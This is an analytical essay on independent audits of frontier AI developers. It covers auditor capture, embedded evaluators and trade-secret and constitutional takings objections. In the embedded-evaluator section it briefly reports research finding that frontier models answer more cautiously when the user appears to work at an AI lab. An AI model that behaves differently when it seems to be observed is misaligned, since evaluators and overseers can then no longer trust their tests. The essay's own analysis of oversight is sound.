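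The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, a modest average change, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This matters for AI because reviews are meant to change what companies do, and here more honest reports did that.

The researchers tested the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. The AI market also differs from Gujarat's in ways that affect some of the changes more than others.

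Central payment should be easy to adapt to frontier AI audits. If eight developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, the state could collect the $40 million from them and pay the auditors itself. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $5 million is 0.05%. Auditors would no longer depend on their clients for their fees, though they could still hope to sell them other services.

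Random assignment would be limited by the small number of firms. If five are competent and three of them sell other services to the developer, only two are left to draw from. The draw would still stop the developer from sounding out every firm and picking the most lenient. The state would have to check for conflicts beforehand, and a developer could reasonably ask to exclude a firm that also advises a close rival.

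A second reviewer can verify an auditor's factual findings by rereading the same filter logs or checking the same release dates, but cannot settle whether a lapse was "material", because that is a judgment. Paying auditors for accuracy on that question would be risky, because they would earn more by guessing what the second reviewer would say than by giving their own view. Accuracy bonuses should therefore cover only factual findings.

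Gujarat also had enough plants for the researchers to tell whether the reform worked. With only eight AI developers, a year of stricter reports could be due to stricter auditors, worse conduct or chance, so a regulator would have to judge the scheme mainly by its repeat checks.

### Europe's platform audits

The European Union already requires audits in a market with a few very large clients. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as handling illegal content and assessing the risks the service creates for society. When lawmakers passed the Act in 2022, no profession of platform auditors existed either, and the Big Four accounting firms took on much of the work.

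The European safeguards are stronger than those in Illinois. Besides banning fees that depend on the result, the Act bars any auditor that sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The auditor must also promise not to sell the platform such services for the next 12 months, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If Illinois had the 12-month rule, the argument over "financial interest" would matter much less.

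The first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, included negative findings even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors, so company payment does not rule out criticism. But the overall opinions are a poor guide to how strict the auditors were. Auditors grade each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed one minor duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that failed ten serious ones. Illinois has the opposite problem, because "substantially complied" can cover several failures. In both places, readers need to see the findings for each duty.

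A more serious weakness is that where a duty is vague, the platform supplies the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. The auditor can comment on them, but an auditor who mostly accepts them can be thorough and still test the company against a standard it wrote. Before the Act passed, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that a handful of powerful platforms could capture their auditors. Auditors of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients, and a safety framework is itself a standard that the company wrote.

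### Licenses, registers and immunity

The risk of losing a license gives an auditor a reason to be rigorous even when that might lose it the client. Under the FRONTIER Act, as it reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, report its sources of funding and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It would also have to submit a plan describing its methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO departed materially from its plan, lost its independence or used methods that technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

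That last rule gives an IVO a reason not to be lenient, which payment by the client does not. The bill would also let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one, much like Gujarat's repeat checks. Section 10 of the Illinois Act has no comparable power. But the developer would still choose and pay its IVO, and the bill does not explain how an organization can be independent of an industry that supplies most of its income. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were and whether there were enough of them. The separate compliance auditors in the bill would not need a license.

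In return, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except in cases of death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

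Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable. If a model helped cause $50 billion of damage, a lawsuit could destroy any evaluator, and few organizations would accept that risk for an assessment fee. Those that did might refuse to put anything useful in writing. But the July text goes too far. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw and an attack using the model then destroyed a power grid without injuring anyone, the grid's owners could recover nothing from the IVO. An IVO could never be held liable for gross carelessness alone, even if people died.

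Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbor. It would protect good-faith auditors only if they followed established best practices, and it would avoid leaving a gap in liability. The bill's immunity depends mainly on whether the evaluator held a license on the day of the assessment. Capping damages, except in cases of gross negligence, would let evaluators buy insurance and still give them a reason to be careful.

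States have started to build parts of such a system. According to the Transparency Coalition, California passed two measures in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state should license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

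California's register may matter most for the Illinois audits, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California and auditors would probably do much of the work on site. A register can keep out unqualified people and let the state remove bad auditors, but it does little about a capable auditor who is afraid of losing a client.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. It could also assign and pay auditors. Accounting offers a partial precedent for this, because listed companies fund the oversight board through a compulsory fee but still hire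 their own auditors.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a different kind of reviewer, a team of outside evaluators to whom each frontier developer would give ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals and called on governments to require it of them. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team that received this access in October has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

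The main advantage of an evaluator inside the company is that they can attend the meeting where a release is decided, whereas a yearly auditor has to reconstruct the decision from minutes and people's memories. An evaluator who is there every day can also see whether staff change their habits when the auditor arrives.

Critics expect the evaluators to lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that the evaluators would get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff, and would then find it hard to criticize people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also object to Anthropic's right to redact what the evaluators publish.

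Amodei points to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, but the comparison supports the critics as much as it supports him. Supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. Yet a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis. Evaluators who are there only at the company's invitation would be under more pressure to defer.

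*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluators, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's large Claude business makes the second condition hard to meet.

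Daily access may not show evaluators how a model behaves with ordinary users. Krywko reports that in August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who works through an employee's account should repeat important tests as a member of the public.

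The risk of capture is a better reason to limit what embedded evaluators decide than to exclude them. They can collect evidence throughout the year and pass it to a separate auditor who works outside the company and signs the yearly report. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, as would requiring the company to explain to a regulator any decision to end the arrangement. In his November essay, Amodei lists embedded evaluators and "testing and auditing" as two separate elements of future legislation. Illinois does not require the evaluator and the auditor to be separate, so the same organization could spend a year inside a developer and then audit the safeguards it had helped to assess.

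## The objections from trade secrecy

Whether reviewers are based in the developer's office or visit once a year, they will see information that rival developers would pay for. Much of it will meet the two legal conditions for a trade secret: the developer makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and it has commercial value because it is secret. But some of the information a developer would prefer to hide will not meet both conditions.

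### What counts as a secret

Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret. This can include weights, algorithms, system prompts, research ideas, business strategy and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has achieved a new capability can be a trade secret while it stays confidential. The table roughly classifies the information a compliance review might involve.

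| Information | Is it a trade secret? | Is it dangerous to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost certainly, unless anyone can download them | Yes, because a thief can remove the safeguards |
| Training methods | Usually, unless the developer has published them | Sometimes, because they can help others build equally dangerous models |
| Evaluation procedures | Sometimes; a new and cheaper test may qualify, but a standard one does not | Yes for detailed questions about weapons, otherwise seldom |
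| Safeguard designs | Sometimes | Yes, if they reveal how to get past a filter |
| Unreleased capabilities | Usually, until the company announces them | Sometimes, as with a new way of breaking into networks |
| Failed research | Yes, if knowing of it would save a rival time or money | Seldom |
| Release schedules | Usually, until the release | Seldom |
| Dates of tests, approvals and missed steps | Seldom | Seldom |

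A compliance review relies heavily on dates, approvals and missed steps. A rival gains nothing from learning that a developer ran its hacking test on May 3, or that an executive forgot to sign a form. The developer may badly want to hide the missing signature because it fears the reaction of customers and regulators, but trade secret law protects an advantage over competitors. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, doubt that a company would openly argue that a harmful effect of its AI has competitive value.

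If a developer spent $20 million on a training technique that failed, a rival who hears about this negative result can avoid spending money on the same technique. A model's failure on a safety test is also a negative result, but it rarely helps anyone build a better product, and a report can usually mention it without describing how the developer trained the model.

Evaluation procedures are harder to classify. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The test would be a genuine secret, and the developer could justify withholding the entire procedure from the public, even though outsiders would need it to judge the results.

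Illinois lists cybersecurity, public safety and national security separately from trade secrets as grounds for redaction. The separation is sensible because keeping a release date secret has no commercial value after the release, but a gap in a weapons filter remains dangerous until someone fixes it. A developer might even want to warn its rivals about the gap, since their filters may have it too, but it would not want to share a training method with them. Farley and Lansang note, however, that for the most advanced systems the same details can be both commercial and national security secrets.

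### Who has objected

Trade groups hardly used the secrecy argument in the public debate over the Illinois audit, and the three documents cited here don't mention trade secrets. Testifying for NetChoice, Bos (2026) said in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards", and also objected to the cost and to vague definitions. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned of "process for process's sake" and asked for a feasibility study first. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) told the bill's sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards.

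TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on May 20 that without national standards, auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The head of a coalition of AI startups complained about the expense. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own some of the trade secrets at stake, testified in support of the bill.

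One reason for the silence may be that legislators had already dealt with the problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, gave the auditor "unredacted materials as necessary" and did not mention confidentiality. It also let state officials read the audit report with only the redactions required by federal law. The final Act lets developers impose confidentiality terms and other security rules on the auditor and redact trade secrets from the state's copy of the report too. Schweikert reports that Anthropic, the state emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI were involved in the later amendments but does not say who asked for which change.

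The trade-secrecy argument could still return. Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that industry lobbyists plan to seek changes to the law before it takes effect.

Outside Illinois, secrecy objections are easier to find. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2023 that audits "can expose confidential and proprietary information, including trade secrets", according to Martinez's commentary for the *American University Business Law Review*. The company has since invited outside evaluators, so it evidently thinks the risk is manageable. Martinez also cites the law firm Latham & Watkins and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, which both warned in 2025 that California's SB 53 could expose developers' intellectual property. They objected to disclosure rules, since SB 53 as passed requires no audit.

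Auditors may also raise the objection. Farley and Lansang expect them to resist revealing their methods to other auditors, particularly if those methods use AI. A regulator checking an audit could then face secrecy claims from both the developer and the auditor.

### Leaks to competitors through the reviewer

*How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* (Suarez and Haie, 2025), by two lawyers at the firm Steptoe, warns that information disclosed under AI laws may reach competitors, and that several documents can together reveal a secret even if none of them does so alone. This is an argument against audits only if the reviewer needs to see valuable secrets, the reviewer also deals with the developer's rivals, and a confidentiality contract cannot keep what the reviewer learns out of those other dealings.

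The first premise is partly true. Reviewers can check most commitments without seeing weights or training methods, but staff interviews and internal memos will often contain fragments of those methods. The second premise is clearly true, more so than in most industries, because so few organizations can do the work. METR, for example, examined four rival developers in a single exercise in early 2026.

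The third premise is much weaker. Companies already accept auditors who also work for their rivals. The Big Four accounting firms audited nearly every company in the S&P 500 in 2017, so many competitors must have shared an auditor. Financial accounts reveal less than a training method does, so a closer comparison is with penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. A tester who finds a way to access a model's weights knows something more damaging than almost anything in a compliance file.

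AI developers already risk exposing secrets to outsiders. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises them that they can extend to auditors their existing rules for outsiders who access proprietary weights, try to break safeguards or assess security. Employees can also take secrets to a new employer. Waymo's case accusing Uber of taking its self-driving secrets centered on an engineer who had changed employers. People who change jobs probably carry far more knowledge between AI developers than auditors would.

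Part of the trade-secrecy objection applies even to a fully confidential review. A useful fact about training can fit into one sentence, and a reviewer who has learned at one company that a technique fails could unintentionally influence a rival, perhaps by looking surprised when its staff propose the same technique. No contract can make the reviewer forget, and the first company would struggle to prove a breach. This is a good reason to keep training methods out of routine compliance work and to use different staff for competing developers, but it does little to justify having no review.

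### A larger target for thieves

A reviewer who stores a developer's secrets gives thieves another place to steal them from. If the reviewer's defenses are weaker than the developer's, the reviewer becomes the easier target. Homewood and colleagues take this risk seriously because a reviewer may learn about a developer's suppliers, security systems and internal procedures, all of which could help someone plan an attack.

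As evidence, they cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The abstract of that study, *Third-party induced cyber incidents* (Benaroch, 2021), gives 246 out of a sample of 1,397 incidents, which is about 18%, or 12 a year. But the study was prompted by concern about growing reliance on outside services such as cloud computing. A cloud provider may hold a client's data and run its systems every day, while an auditor may read some files for a few weeks. The count shows that outsiders can be a source of breaches, but it is of very little use for estimating how often auditors are.

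More recent figures are higher. Mishra's *Managing Cyber Risk* presents an analysis of almost 700 incidents reported at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, in the two years to January 2024. A third of them, around 230, involved the compromise of a supplier or other third party. Even if each of these hit a different company, that is about 4% of the companies in the index per year. The typical company has many suppliers, and at a company with 100, the yearly risk would average about 0.04% per supplier.

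That average is probably too low for an auditor of frontier AI, which would hold secrets from several companies that foreign intelligence services want to steal from. METR has already had two security incidents, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A government office with copies of the same material would also be an attractive target. Farley and Lansang cite hedge funds that feared leaks of their trading strategies once they had to report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

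On the other hand, a review can make theft less likely by finding weaknesses. Banks and cloud companies, which have some of the strictest security needs, routinely let private firms review their security, and Homewood and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of a serious theft each year, and the reviewer's copies add a separate 1% chance. The combined risk is:

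1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%

If the review finds a flaw and fixing it cuts the developer's own risk to 4%, the combined risk becomes:

1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 4.96%

These numbers are invented, but they show that even a modest improvement in the developer's security could offset the extra exposure. A review that doesn't examine security would add the exposure without the improvement.

Third-party review also doesn't require stored copies, though the objection assumes it does. In Illinois, the developer can require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises and take nothing away. The objection is strong when sensitive files would go to an auditor's laptop or a state office, but much weaker when the auditor reads them in a guarded room.

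### Loss of legal protection

A developer keeps its legal protection for a trade secret when it shares the secret with an outside reviewer, as long as the reviewer has agreed to keep it confidential.

Suarez and Haie offer mostly practical advice. They tell companies to identify their secrets before sharing anything, label them conspicuously, sign nondisclosure agreements, limit what recipients may do with the information, and reserve the right to check that recipients are protecting it. They call accidental public disclosure one of the biggest risks in trade secret law.

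An audit could expose a trade secret if an engineer explained a training method in an interview, the auditor included it in the report as background, and nobody noticed before the report went online. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report, which should be enough time to catch such a passage if someone who understands the technology reads it.

Trade secrets could also become public through public-records requests. The Illinois General Assembly removed much of this risk by exempting unredacted audit reports, and any of the auditor's notes and working papers that reach the state, from the Freedom of Information Act. Loss of legal protection is therefore a sound objection to publishing a secret, but not to a confidential review.

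### Promises to suppliers and partners

Developers also hold other people's secrets, because they license data and often work with outside specialists to build and run safety tests. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may use a partner's data set. If the developer has promised to keep that data confidential and an auditor needs to see it, the developer may have to break either its contract or the law requiring the review.

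Martinez raised this problem about California's SB 53, which requires some reports to the state. Contracts usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but Martinez notes that some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary, so that exception may not cover them. Federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. A routine yearly filing would not normally qualify.

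The Illinois audit should cause less trouble, because the Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. A developer can therefore tell a partner that the law requires the disclosure, though the partner might reply that the auditor didn't need its data. Developers can't make this argument for voluntary reviews, such as the nonbinding audits that six companies promised the White House in December. A company that shows a partner's data to one of those auditors without permission could be in breach of contract.

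The remedy is to change the contracts. Martinez recommends adding exceptions for the specific safety law, and possibly advance notice so that the partner can take precautions. Developers have until 2028 to do this for Illinois. A partner with strong bargaining power, such as the only supplier of an important chip, might refuse, but most partners would have little reason to.

The Illinois Act's rules on publication leave a smaller gap. They permit redactions to protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but do not mention a partner's. To redact a partner's information, the developer would have to argue that another law requires it to protect that information. Martinez considers this argument uncertain under California's similar wording. Legislators could close the gap by adding a few words to the Act.

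### Reports that become evidence in lawsuits

Cooley, the law firm that has written most directly about this objection, warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may serve as evidence in investigations, enforcement actions or litigation. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit.

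The factual premises are correct. An auditor records where the company fell short, the attorney general gets a copy, and much of the report becomes public. The Act creates no private right to sue, according to Latham & Watkins, but someone harmed by a model might still sue for ordinary negligence and cite the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger. The exemption from public-records requests would not necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to produce the unredacted version.

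But this objection has little to do with trade secrecy. The company fears being held responsible for a violation, and accountability is part of the audit's purpose. An audit can also help a company in court. Cooley lists concrete proof of compliance among its benefits, and a developer that fixed every deviation its auditor found would be in a better position than one that had never checked for any.

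The stronger version of the objection is that if every admission can be used in a lawsuit, staff will say less and lawyers will edit more, so the auditor may learn less about real risks. Farley and Lansang propose suspending liability for a limited period after a failed audit while the company fixes its system. That might be reasonable for hiring software, but it would be a poor rule for frontier models because it would protect a developer that kept running a model with a known and dangerous flaw. A narrower rule could stop private plaintiffs from using employees' statements to the auditor but still let them prove the same facts with other evidence.

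The objection applies to any review that produces a written record, even a confidential review, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it never published. That is a reason to give candid interviews some protection, but keeping the findings from the attorney general would defeat the purpose of a legal audit.

### Secrecy as a cover

Companies also have reasons to claim more trade secrecy than they are entitled to. Hattingh explains that the definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can often make some argument for withholding an embarrassing fact, and that usually only a court can settle whether the fact qualifies. Until then, the company can redact the fact as a trade secret, and the redaction stands if nobody has a way to challenge it.

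Hattingh places AI in a longer history of expanding secrecy claims, with three examples that show different problems: fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the software that American courts use in sentencing.

Fracking companies pump fluid underground to release oil and gas, and people who live nearby want to know what is in it. Wyoming withheld the names of some of the chemicals as trade secrets. In 2014, in a case Farley and Lansang cite, the state's supreme court sided with a group that had asked for the names. The ruling suggests that officials should not simply accept a company's claim of trade secrecy, but it does not prove that the chemicals had no commercial value.

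The tobacco companies had a stronger claim to secrecy. Massachusetts passed a law that would have let it publish cigarette ingredients to protect public health, but a federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002. The recipes were plausibly valuable to competitors, and smokers had an interest in knowing what they inhaled. A trade secret can therefore be genuine and still conceal a danger. How far governments can compel disclosure in such cases is a constitutional question.

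A defendant sentenced with the help of software may be unable to check how it produced its result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence after the trial judge had considered a risk score, although the program's maker treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits. The secrecy claim was plausible, since a rival could perhaps have copied the formula, but secrecy also made errors harder for defendants to find.

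An audit of hiring software is the closest example of what could go wrong in frontier AI. HireVue, which sells AI tools for assessing job candidates, hired ORCAA to audit one of its products. Farley and Lansang report that the audit found the company met a legal standard for nondiscrimination, but that ORCAA had not evaluated the models more likely to be biased. A nondisclosure agreement covered the full findings, so ORCAA could not answer critics who called the narrow audit misleading. A contract that stops an auditor from describing what it examined protects the client's reputation much more than its technology.

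Frontier developers have the same temptation. The redactions in Anthropic's August risk report made the company's monitoring look stronger. Anthropic may still have had a legitimate security reason for them, because a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it.

Past overclaiming is a reason to check secrecy claims, but it doesn't show which ones are unjustified. If 30 of a developer's 100 redactions are unjustified, rejecting them all would expose 70 genuine secrets and accepting them all would hide 30 facts that the public should have, so someone has to review each redaction. Hattingh reasonably doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or the legal expertise to decide the ambiguous cases. But an auditor can settle many of the factual points, such as whether the information was already public, whether the company had restricted access to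 it, and whether the passage describes a method that a rival could use or only a test that the company failed to run.

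## What the law allows governments to compel

The US Constitution limits what the government can do with a developer's genuine trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment, which also binds the states, forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A developer could argue that an audit law takes its trade secrets. No court has ruled on that argument for a review of frontier AI, but courts have decided similar cases about pesticides and cigarettes, and a case about AI training data is on appeal.

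### The steps of a takings claim

Courts usually weigh three factors, which come from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about Grand Central Terminal. They are the economic harm to the owner, the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. A developer that challenged an audit law would have to succeed at each of these steps:

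| Step | What the developer would have to show | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Specific information that the law makes it reveal is a trade secret | Test dates, approvals and missed steps seldom have value to a rival |
| Loss | The recipient may pass the secret on, or use it for someone else's benefit | Illinois lets the developer bind its auditor to confidentiality |
| Expectation | It reasonably expected the government to leave the information secret | The state may have announced its rules in advance |
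| Balance | The harm to the developer outweighs the public purpose | The purpose is to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage |
| Compensation | The government has not paid for what it took | Courts normally award money and leave the law in force |

### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data in dispute. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data to judge a rival's application and to disclose safety data to most people who asked. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked both practices.

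In a case brought by Monsanto, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. A secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so it made no difference that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure. The EPA argued that the federal scheme displaced state property law. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress eliminate any property right without compensation.

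Whether disclosure would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had handed over the data.

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided at the time | Is disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No rule on disclosing safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish agreed trade secrets or use them for rivals | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
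| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could publish much of the safety data, and use it for rivals after a set period | No |

In the middle period, the government had given an explicit guarantee, and Monsanto relied on it. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway because it wanted the registrations. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a voluntary exchange, provided the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

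The earliest period is the most surprising, because the pesticide law did not address disclosure at the time. Another statute made it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authorization, but the justices did not treat that as a promise of secrecy, since Congress could authorize disclosure later. They reasoned that a company should have foreseen this because pesticides had long worried the public.

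The justices lifted the trial judge's order against part of the law because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. They did not strike that part down, as Hattingh wrote in 2025. The government could therefore publish a trade secret and pay compensation based on the market value the secret lost. If publishing a training method cost a developer $50 million in competitive advantage, the government might owe about that much.

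### Philip Morris and the missing promise

Massachusetts lost a similar case even though it had promised nothing. A 1996 state law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it would not be a taking. The companies sued before submitting their lists, so a court could not settle the case based on the terms of submission.

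Torruella's (2002) lead opinion for a federal appeals court in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* found that the general legal background gave tobacco companies some reasonable expectation of secrecy. Massachusetts had protected trade secrets since at least 1868. Federal law required only a combined list of the ingredients used in tobacco products, and food makers could write "flavoring" on a label without naming each substance. The companies had tried and failed to copy each other's products through chemical analysis, and Massachusetts did not dispute that publishing ingredient lists would probably destroy the secrecy of their formulas.

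That expectation and the potentially huge economic loss might not have been enough for Torruella. The decisive point was that Massachusetts could destroy the secrets completely on a showing that publication "could" help. He also rejected the argument that the companies had a choice because they could stop selling in the state. Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in return for its data, and he did not consider permission to sell a lawful product a comparable benefit.

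Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result for a simpler reason. He thought that once an owner reasonably expects secrecy, disclosure without compensation is a taking, and courts need not weigh the public benefit. Torruella replied that this rule would endanger many existing laws, including one that lets the EPA disclose secrets about toxic chemicals to prevent an unreasonable risk. The third judge dissented.

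The ruling is a weaker precedent than its result suggests, because no two judges shared the same reasoning and the decision does not bind courts in Illinois or California. The order blocking the law survived partly because Massachusetts had failed to argue that compensation was the proper remedy, a mistake that a state defending an AI law would be unlikely to repeat.

The tobacco companies gave Texas the same kind of brand-by-brand lists without a lawsuit, because Texas kept trade secrets confidential. They also complied with a Minnesota law that made public which products contained certain substances. Torruella thought some combination of the two approaches might achieve what Massachusetts wanted. A compliance review that discloses trade secrets to a reviewer bound to confidentiality and publishes specific findings would be much closer to that combination than to the Massachusetts law.

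### xAI's challenge in California

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law applies to models released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

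Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and then asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. In its motion, xAI argued that applying the law to it would take its trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. It also argued that the law was too vague for anyone to follow.

*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) considers two theories of the takings claim. Under the more aggressive one, AB 2013 is a taking "per se", meaning it appropriates the property or wipes out its value, so a court need not balance the usual factors. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. Even a developer with a valuable new rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters data without disclosing the rule.

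xAI has better arguments under the second theory, which relies on the three factors. It cannot avoid the law by withdrawing a model it released in 2023. The public's need for the information is also less obvious than with food ingredients, and confidential reports to a regulator might meet some of that need. But Hattingh doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected permanent secrecy in such a new field. California already required disclosures about products such as cookware and pesticides, and there was no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data.

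On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

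A developer that challenged an audit law in such general terms would probably fail at the first step too. It would have to identify a particular method that an auditor had demanded and explain how a rival could use it. It could ask to file those details under seal to keep the secret from becoming public.

The March order is still the latest ruling on xAI's claims, and the judge has since paused the case in his court during the appeal. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the company still hasn't named a specific secret. One appeals judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's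 power to demand information would end. Because the appeal concerns only temporary relief, a win for xAI would suspend the law's enforcement against it but leave the constitutional questions open.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries of their training data. If the attorney general accepts those as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why a similar summary would harm it more than it harms them.

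### Showing secrets to a bound auditor

A takings claim against the Illinois audit would probably fail at the second step. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that owners lose a trade secret when they disclose it to people with no obligation to keep it confidential, and the Illinois Act lets the developer impose that obligation on its auditor.

The claim against the state would be stronger if a law forced a developer to admit an auditor that refused to sign a confidentiality agreement or that could use what it learned to work on a competitor's models. If an auditor broke its contract and leaked a secret, the developer's natural claim would be against the auditor, because the state would not have authorized the leak.

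### Giving secrets to a regulator

Illinois lets developers redact trade secrets from the state's copy of the audit report, which largely avoids a takings claim over that copy. A stricter law could require developers to submit an unredacted copy that the state would keep confidential, as Texas did with cigarette ingredients.

*Monsanto* also shows that a government can take a secret without publishing it. In the protected years, the EPA had promised not to use agreed trade secrets to assess rivals' products, so breaking that promise could be a taking even if no outsider saw the data. A similar dispute could arise if an AI developer gave an agency a new and unusually efficient test for dangerous biological skills, under a law that limited its use to that developer's models. If the agency then ran the test on a rival's model, the developer could claim compensation for its lost advantage.

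Sharing such a test might be excellent safety policy. Lawmakers who want agencies to share tests should say so before the agencies collect them, and could make those who benefit pay. The pesticide law, for example, required later applicants to offer compensation for certain data, with arbitration if the companies could not agree on a price.

### Publishing secrets

Laws that force publication are the most exposed to takings claims. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act reduce this risk by letting developers redact trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a safety valve, though he accepts that they may leave the public less informed. Hattingh adds that laws about catastrophic risk serve a more urgent public interest than a requirement to summarize training data.

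A law that required publication of some genuine secrets might also survive, depending on its wording. Massachusetts had to show only that publication "could" help. A law that allowed publication only where it was necessary to protect people from a serious and specific danger would give a court a much stronger public interest to weigh against developers' interest in secrecy. The law would be even more likely to survive if it applied only to information that developers created after it passed.

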